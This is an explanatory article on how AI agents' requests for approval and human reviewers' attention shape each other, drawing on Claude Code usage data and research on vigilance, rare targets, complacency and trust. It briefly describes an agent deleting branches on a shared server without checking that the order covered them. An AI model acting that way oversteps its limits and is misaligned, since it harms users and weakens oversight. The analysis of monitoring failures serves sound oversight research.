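# How AI Deferral and Human Vigilance Change Each Other Over Repeated Use

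## What are AI deferral and human vigilance, and how do they affect each other?

AI deferral is when an AI system could act alone but instead hands the decision to a person or asks for approval. Human vigilance is a person's readiness to notice rare errors over a long period of watching. When the same people supervise the same system day after day, how often the system defers affects how closely they check what it hands over, which in turn affects what the system or its developer learns about when to defer.

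Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a developer's own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the program originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. On the first day, a developer might read every command and look up the unfamiliar ones. By the hundredth day, the same developer has approved thousands of harmless commands, and may approve the next one before reading all of it or may have turned the approval requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage figures from Anthropic that are consistent with this change. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions; after roughly 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often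 while it works, in about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. So some of them still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step.

Each question the agent asks the developer is a *request*, one instance of deferral, and the developer is the *reviewer*. *Checking* is the effort the reviewer spends finding out whether the proposed action is right. An *override* is a rejection or correction. The *catch rate* is the probability that the reviewer notices a wrong or harmful item, and the approval rate does not determine it. A reviewer who approves 97 out of 100 requests has a perfect catch rate if the other three were the only harmful ones, and a catch rate of zero if all the harmful ones were among the 97. *Approval fatigue* is the habit, formed after many requests, of approving them without reading them.

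### Deferring and obeying

Deferring is easy to confuse with obeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines obedience as following a human's order. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference as leaving certain decisions to humans, possibly even when the AI system believes it understands better. Unlike obedience, which starts with a person's order, deferral starts with the AI recognising that a decision is one to hand over.

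An AI agent can carry out an order without deferring to the user about what the order covers, as in an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log. A user told the agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, without asking whether the order extended to the server. More deference is not always better. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* gives the example of a system that runs a city's electrical grid and defers to one person on whether to shut it down.

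Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, reduce deferral to a pair of simultaneous choices. The AI either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. Human judgment can alter the outcome in only one of the four combinations, when the AI asks and the human oversees. If the AI asks and the human trusts, the proposed action goes through exactly as if there had been no request. (The model leaves out interruptions of the kind Claude Code users make.)

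The AI and the reviewer together therefore stop *a* × *q* of harmful actions, where *a* is the share the AI asks about and *q* is the reviewer's catch rate. If *a* is 90% and *q* is 50%, they stop 45%. If the AI instead asks about everything and the extra load lowers the catch rate to 30%, they stop only 30%, even though the AI defers more.

### The loop, step by step

The AI's rule for when to ask determines how many requests the reviewer gets and what share of them matter, meaning that a careful reviewer would override them. If an agent takes 200 actions in a day, two of them harmful, and asks about all 200, one request in 100 matters. If a good risk filter selects 20 actions, including both harmful ones, the reviewer gets a tenth as many requests and one in ten matters. Dropping nine-tenths of the requests at random would reduce the load just as much, but on average it would leave the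 share at one in 100 and let most of the harm through without review.

Load and share then affect attention. Some of the better field data come from medicine, where software interrupts clinicians with reminders and warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept each one. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was associated with a 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Clinicians who have stopped reading reminders dismiss them, whereas a developer who has stopped reading commands approves them.

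A reviewer's attention in turn affects how many overrides the AI or its maker sees. On the day with 200 requests, a reviewer with a catch rate of 50% overrides one request on average and approves 99.5% of them. A reviewer with a catch rate of 5% overrides an average of one request every ten such days and approves 99.95%. Their approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point, although the second reviewer misses nearly twice as many harmful actions.

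Finally, the record of approvals and overrides changes how often the AI asks, sometimes because the system learns from it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explores whether a language model can predict a user's future permission decisions from past ones. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe Hedwig, a system that learns from developers' decisions and feedback when a coding agent should seek their input. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, they caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A system that mistakes fatigue for preference will ask less often because the reviewer has stopped reading its requests.

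Users can also change how often the AI asks for approval. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval. Users had turned off the prompts and accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

The maker of an AI system has the most influence over how deferral and vigilance affect each other. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Anthropic suspected that users were approving prompts reflexively and ran a study to test this. The 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic then made the classifier the default approver on its individual and team subscriptions. The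 agent now asks less often because requests that nobody reads don't protect anyone, not because Anthropic took the approvals to mean that users were satisfied. The program still goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### A fast clock and a slow clock

These changes happen at two speeds. Within a session, over minutes or hours, attention falls as requests pile up. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for people's tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer they work on a task. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through requests faster from the start.

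Over weeks and months of uneventful use, people come to trust the AI and change their settings and routines to match. The rise in fully automatic sessions among experienced Claude Code users is an example. The AI's behavior also changes at two speeds. Claude Code can return to manual approval mid-session, whereas a new default takes a product release. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) builds a similar division into a general model, with a fast loop of observing and intervening and a slow loop in which both parties adapt.

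The clinic data separate the two. Ancker and colleagues found that the number of reminders per visit strongly affected acceptance, but acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after launch. However, they cite an earlier study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a rest may restore a tired reviewer but will do little to undo six months of growing trust.

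### Too many requests, and too few

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares an agent that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. Most people would call the second safer. Turan's simulation gives a reason to doubt it. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity *C*, and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until only 20% is left:

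*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer's reliability falls to 60% by the 45th request and reaches its minimum at the 65th. Turan tested this reviewer on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the agent asked about 64% of all actions, compared with 57% when it asked about every action. Turan acknowledges that the best asking rate is below 100% because of the fatigue curve the model assumes. Nobody has yet fitted that curve to real reviewers of agent actions.

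Too many requests weaken checking partly because people are overloaded and partly because they learn to take the requests less seriously. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces this second effect to designers who set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most alarms are then false, so operators lose trust in them and respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry wolf phenomenon.

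The most obvious harm from an agent asking too little is that harmful actions run without review. Rarity also affects the reviewer. In the experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people found rare targets more slowly and missed more of them. Because the targets themselves were rare, the result applies to requests that matter, not to requests in general. An agent that almost never errs makes those requests rare however often it asks, and one that asks about everything can overload the reviewer with requests of which few matter.

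### When less checking is neglect

A fall in checking does not prove that anything has gone wrong, since an agent that errs less deserves less of it. *Neglect* is a lasting state in which checking is below what the error rate and the stakes justify, so that avoidable errors pass. To make this testable, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *L* the loss when a harmful one goes through, *c* the cost of a careful check, and *d* the amount by which a careful check raises the catch rate above that of a glance. A careful check is worth making when

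*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that a harmful one destroys ten hours of work, and that careful reading raises the catch rate from 5% to 65%. A check then saves 0.001 × 0.6 × 600 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds. A reviewer can reasonably decline a two-minute investigation, but habitually skipping a ten-second look is neglect. If the agent improves to one harmful request in 10,000, the saving drops to about two seconds, and skipping the ten-second look becomes reasonable. If the developer then uses the same agent on a live customer database, where a mistake does a hundred times as much damage, the saving rises to 3.6 minutes. Leaving the requests unread for months is now neglect, although the reviewer's behaviour has not changed. The loss *L* has to include losses to everyone the action affects, or a reviewer who bears none of the damage could never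 count as neglectful.

When nobody knows *p*, as is often the case, a second test is to change the conditions and see whether the person starts checking again. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a factory worker who no longer glances up at an approaching robot. The worker may be merely habituated, or may be complacent, which means checking the machine less than its error rate and the stakes justify. An observer can tell which only when the robot behaves unusually, because a merely habituated worker will then look up again.

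Existing studies seldom measure every term. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and their comments per review fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and better code would also attract fewer comments. Anthropic's experiment measured the catch rate directly, but the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so the 13.6% may understate what developers catch when their own projects are at risk.

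### How little research covers both sides

Few studies follow the AI's habits and the person's together. Moghaddam and Alipour sorted 50 works on adaptive human-AI collaboration by who adapts to whom:

| Who adapts | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a single encounter) | 23 |
| The AI, to the person | 8 |
| The person, to the AI | 12 |
| Each to the other | 7 |

To study the slower effects on either timescale, researchers would at least need to observe people and AI for more than one episode. Only 11 of the 50 studies did so.

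In an earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) counted two-way adaptation in 69 of 82 papers. That count is weak evidence of how common such work is, because they searched for terms such as "co-learning" and "mutual adaptation", and their criteria called for two-way learning. Many of the studies they collected concern robots, rehabilitation devices or interfaces that read muscle and brain signals, and the average sample was about 20 people. None of the study objectives they list is about a person who tires of approving requests.

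Research on learning to defer trains models to choose, case by case, between their own answer and a human's. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), most of this research assumes that the human expert's reliability is fixed. A model built on that assumption can learn when to defer and to whom, but it can't account for how its deferrals affect the expert's reliability.

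## Why do people watching a reliable machine miss its failures?

People watching a machine that seldom fails may miss a failure because they have been watching too long (the vigilance decrement), because failures are rare (the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target), or because the machine has worked well so far and other tasks need attention (automation complacency). All three can affect the same developer approving an AI agent's requests, and a low catch rate alone doesn't show which is the cause. Laboratory experiments can separate their effects.

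### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes how Mackworth imitated the job in a laboratory. Participants watched a six-inch pointer travel around a plain white face, one step per second. They had to report whenever it skipped a step, which happened about 12 times per half-hour, or once in every 150 steps. Some participants watched for two hours without a break, while others did two half-hour sessions half an hour apart.

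In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that people on the two-hour watch caught about 84% of the skips in the first half-hour and 74% in the second. The decline then nearly stopped, with 73% caught in the third half-hour and 72% in the fourth. The half-hour break restored performance completely.

Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. They did worse overall, but improved sharply after an hour, when the call came and a voice encouraged them to try harder. The encouragement may not have caused the improvement, because Mackworth told a further group to be on high alert whenever a second display showed an aircraft in a danger zone, and this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) classes both the call and the rest break as salient interruptions.

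The steep early drop appears in group averages, but individual people's curves rarely follow it closely, according to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. They also discuss whether the decrement is an artefact of laboratories, where experimenters give a dull monitoring task to people with nothing at stake. That can't be the entire explanation, because studies of drivers in automated cars and of military surveillance have found similar declines. But it has some support from a study of people reading mammograms, whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall with time.

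### Failing to see, or declining to report

A participant who misses a skip may have become worse at telling skips from ordinary steps, or may now want stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It needs the hit rate *H*, which is the catch rate, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of harmless items that the person reports as targets:

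*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the person tells targets from everything else. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant they are to report a target.

Suppose a watcher starts with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and hits then fall to 72%. If sensitivity has stayed the same and only the criterion has become stricter, false alarms should fall to about 0.3%. Over 300 harmless items, that is a drop from three false alarms to about one, which is very hard to detect. If the watcher made no false alarms to begin with, the rate cannot fall, so a stricter criterion will look like lost sensitivity.

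This problem has kept researchers arguing for six decades about whether people lose sensitivity over time or adopt a stricter criterion for responding. Klein and Feltmate trace the argument to 1963, when one pair of researchers attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and another pair found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s, the evidence suggested that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found falls in sensitivity across many kinds of task. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016), in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks*, replied that a lack of false alarms had produced much of the apparent loss. They asked people to respond to the names of four-legged creatures, and for one group they included a few creatures without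 four legs, which were easier to report by mistake. When they compared only the targets with these lures, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity no longer fell.

McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used a method that depends less on false alarms. Their 356 participants saw 40 pairs of small dots a minute and reported any pair more than a set distance apart. Because the separation varied, the researchers could plot the chance of a report against how obvious the target was. A sideways shift in this curve indicates a change in criterion, a flatter curve indicates a loss of sensitivity, and misses of even the most obvious targets indicate lapses, moments in which people respond without processing what is in front of them. The fast pace and visual noise were meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against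 one. Instead, criteria became stricter and lapses more frequent. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, reached the same conclusion about the criterion with a different task.

Klein and Feltmate think lost sensitivity can't be ruled out in every situation, but results from the better methods now point to criterion shifts and lapses. A tired reviewer can therefore probably still recognise a dangerous command when actually looking at it. The decline may also be smaller for work that involves judgment. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* found more lapses over time in a monitoring task that was cognitive rather than sensory, but only modest effects on what people reported. Reading commands is probably closer to that task than to watching a clock hand.

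### Why attention gives out

The oldest current explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource that only rest can replenish. As evidence, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which more demanding tasks produced steeper declines, and others in which sleep deprivation worsened the decline. The full recovery after the break in Mackworth's experiment also fits this explanation.

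Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested this explanation in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. If keeping watch drains a resource, telling people their scores might make them try harder throughout, but it can't restore the resource. Their performance should start higher but fall just as steeply as it does without scores. In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. During a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, half of them saw their accuracy and the rest saw only a countdown.

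Over nine minutes, sensitivity fell by 0.60 standard deviations without scores and hardly at all with them. Part of the difference arose because the group that received scores improved right after the first one. From the second block of 90 onward, sensitivity fell by 0.50 without scores and 0.27 with them. An 18-minute version with 99 students gave a similar result, with falls of 1.09 and 0.40. But the scores had no effect in a third experiment, with 281 students at another university. Those students were better at the task to begin with, and Robison and colleagues suspect that differences in cognitive ability explain the different result.

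The first two experiments are hard to reconcile with a resource that only rest can refill. They measured the decline mainly as a fall in *d′*, which a stricter criterion or lapses can distort, but the scores also flattened the decline in hits. The third experiment suggests that feedback does not always help.

A rival explanation is that watching is so easy and dull that people's minds wander. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and studies in which people reported more off-task thoughts as the watch went on. The editorial *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes two studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed the decline in performance. They also slowed the rise in mind wandering and in media multitasking, which means turning to other media during a task. It is less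 clear from these studies whether mind wandering causes the misses or whether losing interest causes both.

Overload and boredom could both explain why people miss failures. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, vigilance clearly declined when mental load was low and when it was high, but not when it was intermediate. Later studies haven't always replicated this result.

A third proposal is that executive control, the ability to keep attention on a chosen goal, weakens over time. On this view, the total attentional resource stays constant, but the mind wanders by default and weaker control lets it wander more. The evidence so far is thin. One study found a small correlation between the decline in vigilance and the decline in control, and another found no decline in control. Proponents must also explain why control would weaken if no resource runs out. Some researchers answer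 that people continually, and mostly unconsciously, weigh the task against other things they could be thinking about.

Recent tests support simple depletion the least, but none of the other explanations accounts for all the results. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that several causes act together.

People may also report fewer signals as a watch goes on because they start out expecting more than there are, then learn the true rate and adjust. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation. If it is right, part of what looks like fatigue is people learning how rare the signals are.

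### Rare targets

An approval request stays on the screen until the developer answers it, unlike a skip on Mackworth's clock, which is over in a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and the work of radiologists and airport screeners, who can study each image for as long as they like but still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

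The best-known demonstration that people miss more targets when targets are rare is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Participants searched artificial baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites other experiments in which untrained observers missed 40% or more of the targets when one image in ten or fewer contained one.

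Expertise does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the daily workload. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Since the images were identical, their difficulty can't explain the gap. However, the readers in the session also knew that they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport security officers and drivers looking for road hazards as also susceptible.

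The usual explanation is that people stop looking too soon. After many empty images, a searcher learns that a short look is nearly always enough. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that many misses occur because the searcher never inspects the target before answering "absent". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a second explanation, a response bias in which observers become so used to answering "absent" that they sometimes do so too fast. A developer who has pressed "approve" hundreds of times in a row could make either mistake, by not reading to the end of a long command or by pressing the key before taking in the warning sign.

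Rare targets and time on task can both lower detection within a single session. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment that varied both. Participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for one that was slightly larger than the rest. Depending on the condition, 2% to 36% of rows contained a target. People with rarer targets made fewer hits and fewer false alarms. As the session went on, participants needed stronger evidence to report a target (a stricter criterion), especially where targets were rare, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not change.

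Fewer failures can get through even when a reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests and misses harmful ones at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. If 10% of the requests are harmful, 16 of the 100 harmful ones pass. If the AI improves until only 1% are harmful, the reviewer misses a larger share, but only 3 of the 10 harmful ones pass. People are safer after the improvement, although the reviewer is less useful. It would be dangerous to keep relying on the old catch rate, for example by giving the AI more powerful permissions on the assumption that the reviewer will still stop 84% of its mistakes.

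### Complacency

In the clock and baggage tasks, no machine checks before the person does. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied a task in which one does. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand during four 30-minute sessions. An automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and participants had to step in whenever it missed one.

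The system's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed constant at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with constant reliability noticed 33% of the malfunctions the system missed, while those with variable reliability noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, participants only watched the gauges, with no flying or fuel management to do. They detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. This result distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement. Watching gauges alone is closer to Mackworth's clock, so if dull watching had caused the missed failures, they should have been at least as common in the second experiment. Rarity doesn't fully explain the misses either, because a system that misses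 one malfunction in eight fails fairly often, and people caught those failures when watching was their only task.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed and explained complacency in terms of attention. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and operators attend to the tasks nobody else is doing at the expense of the one the machine seems to be handling. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it, since practice with a reliable machine mostly gives operators more evidence that it works.

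Eye-tracking studies support the idea that attention moves elsewhere. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that operators who missed automation failures looked at the automated display less than those who caught them. But the display's position seems to matter little, since two groups of researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen and both failed to eliminate complacency. A developer can look straight at an approval request in the middle of the screen and still be thinking about the code in the next window.

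Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand. So even a visibly poor machine reduces monitoring somewhat. Researchers also disagree about what counts as complacency. Many infer it from missed failures, which is circular if complacency is then used to explain the misses. Others avoid this by comparing how often someone checks the machine with an optimal rate.

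In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when a machine is more reliable, as they should if reliability loosens attention. Participants supervised an automated system that steered around obstacles, at two levels of reliability, and reported mind wandering about equally often at both. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference. It also does not directly contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, because a complacent operator may be concentrating hard on something else. It does suggest that there are two kinds of inattention. People turn to other work more when a machine seems dependable, but they may daydream however reliable it is. If so, making the machine's failures more noticeable would do little to prevent daydreaming.

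### The first failure

Participants in the 1993 experiment encountered many failures and could learn from them. People who have seen a machine only succeed have not had that chance, and they respond especially poorly to its first error. Researchers call this the first-failure effect.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Some had an automated aid that gave correct advice over several trials and then, without warning, gave either no advice or wrong advice. Losing the advice mainly slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more, because people followed it.

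Following wrong advice is an example of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it and that it affects teams as well as individuals. It is also the more relevant error for approval requests, because an agent that proposes a harmful command presents it as the next sensible step, in the same format as the harmless ones before it.

First failures are hard to study because each participant can have only one, and afterward they know the machine can fail. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands came close to testing first failures, since it gave each tester only one such command. Its low catch rate is therefore better evidence about a reviewer's first encounter with a harmful request than about the fifth.

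### The job that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process tends to leave people with the work they do worst. Designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, but operators still have to do whatever the designers didn't know how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watch for more than about half an hour over a source where little happens. Adding an alarm doesn't solve this, because somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails, which is an even rarer event. A person asked to catch the few risky commands that Anthropic's automated classifier misses would have a similar job, since they would be looking for much rarer events.

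Two further parts of the argument don't depend on attention. A company may use a computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more information into account. The person then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Operators who no longer do the work also lose the skill to do it, yet they will likely have to take over when the situation is unusual and difficult.

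Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too strict. Mackworth's participants still caught more than 70% of the skips after two hours, and in the 1993 study, the people who only watched the gauges did very well over half-hour sessions. Competing work did more harm in that study than monotony. That makes the argument more worrying for AI agents, because most developers use them so that they can do something else.

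### Rest and experience

Rest helps most with the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's half-hour break is the classic case, but much shorter breaks can work too. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Practice can also help. A participant at a 1961 symposium reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next.

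A break is unlikely to cure the rarity effect, because the effect comes from what people have learned about how often targets appear, and they still know it when they return. Recent experience can shift the effect, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, only one of which increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from searchers becoming more willing to report a target.

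Complacency depends on experience with a particular machine. In a 1993 study, people became complacent after twenty minutes with a system whose reliability stayed constant, while people who had seen the system get worse and then better kept checking it. Rest would not undo what either group had learned. But the participants used the system for only two hours, so the study shows how quickly complacency can begin, not how far it goes over months of daily use.

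## How does trust in a machine change with experience?

People learn how much to trust a machine mainly by seeing how often it is right. The complacency experiments measured how many failures people missed, not what they believed about the machine. In other experiments, participants report how reliable they think a machine is, sometimes after every decision, so researchers can see how belief changes with each success or error.

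### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, a distinction most researchers take from John Lee and Katrina See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004). *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) summarises trust as the attitude that determines how willing a person is to rely on a machine when uncertain. A person's reliance may not match their trust. A developer may distrust a coding agent but approve its requests because a deadline is close, or trust it but read every command because the employer insists.

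Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little ignore it when it would help.

A person's trust can match a machine's average accuracy and still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time on routine edits and 60% of the time on database changes, which comes to about 95% overall. A developer who expects 95% everywhere trusts the agent far too much with the database. Trust also has to change when the machine gets better or worse, for example after a software update. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of drivers and automated cars, calls this sensitivity to change "temporal specificity" and treats it as a key test of whether trust is appropriate.

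### What people expect at first

Trust in AI often starts high. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discuss five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Among students who disagreed with it in the first conversation, the model persuaded 84% when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Trust was high from the start and fell only when students saw evidence of errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the model more as it proved accurate.

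How much people trust a machine at first depends on the machine and on what they hear about it. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants took a simulated 28-day jungle trip while a robot fed their pet at home. Their trust began at 5.0 out of 10, then rose to 7.2 after one week, 7.5 after two and 7.8 after three. Most of the gain came in the first week, although the robot worked equally well in the next two.

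Errors can damage trust more when people have high expectations of a machine. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to be flawless and so react strongly when it errs. This may be why people often underestimate machines that are good but imperfect.

### Why one error can outweigh one success

Average trust in the robot rose 2.8 points to 7.8 over three weeks of good service on the jungle trip, then fell 4.4 points to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth week. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* lists this imbalance, known as negativity bias, as one of three regular features of trust over time. The other two are that trust at any moment depends heavily on trust just before it, and that trust stabilizes as people get used to a system.

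The best-known evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whose participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers named this effect "algorithm aversion".

Part of the imbalance follows from simple arithmetic. Many models of learning use the delta rule, in which a person adjusts an estimate of reliability in proportion to how surprising the latest result was:

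new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. If someone thinks a machine is 90% reliable and has a learning rate of 0.1, a success raises the estimate to 91% and an error lowers it to 81%. The error moves the estimate nine times as far because it was nine times as surprising. An ideal Bayesian learner would show the same ratio. If the machine is right nine times in ten, nine successes raise the estimate about as much as one error lowers it, so the estimate stays about right.

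A sharp fall in trust after one error is therefore not necessarily a mistake. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants turned away from a forecaster even after seeing it outperform the alternative, which the arithmetic doesn't justify.

Later studies limit the finding. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called "algorithm appreciation". In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, language models persuaded participants 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A history of accurate advice also increased the models' persuasiveness more than the humans'. But the comparison was with advisers who had been right half the time, so the result could equally mean that errors reduced the models' persuasiveness more.

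Trust lost after a machine's errors can partly recover. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites work by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections restored some of it. Visible failures also don't always reduce trust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after a block with failures, though the experiment had only about 40 participants and the result surprised the researchers.

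### When reliability changes without warning

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022) and *The Perception of Automation Reliability and Acceptance of Automated Advice* (2023), Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues tested whether people notice when a machine gets better or worse. Participants classified ships on a map, saw an automated recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the machine's next classification would be right.

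In the first experiment, the machine was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other over the first 40 ships. For the next 80 ships it was right 75% of the time for both groups, and nobody told them about the change. The second experiment had larger and more frequent changes, with reliability switching between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups and staying at 75% for a third. In the third experiment, participants heard that the machine had been 90% reliable. Its reliability then dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships before returning to 90%.

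On average, people's estimates moved toward the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The latest result also strongly affected each estimate.

Strickland and colleagues reanalysed the data from 240 participants to find out what kind of learning would produce both patterns. The best overall model combined two delta rules, one slow and one fast. In this model, a person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed.

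For the group that started at 90%, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow estimate and 0.35 for the fast one, and the gap needed for a switch was 31 percentage points. Suppose both estimates stand at 90% and the machine makes an error. The slow estimate falls to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap is slightly too small for a switch, so the person reports 87%. After a second error in a row, the person switches to the fast estimate and reports 38%. One success then narrows the gap enough for the person to return to the slow estimate, which is now 85%.

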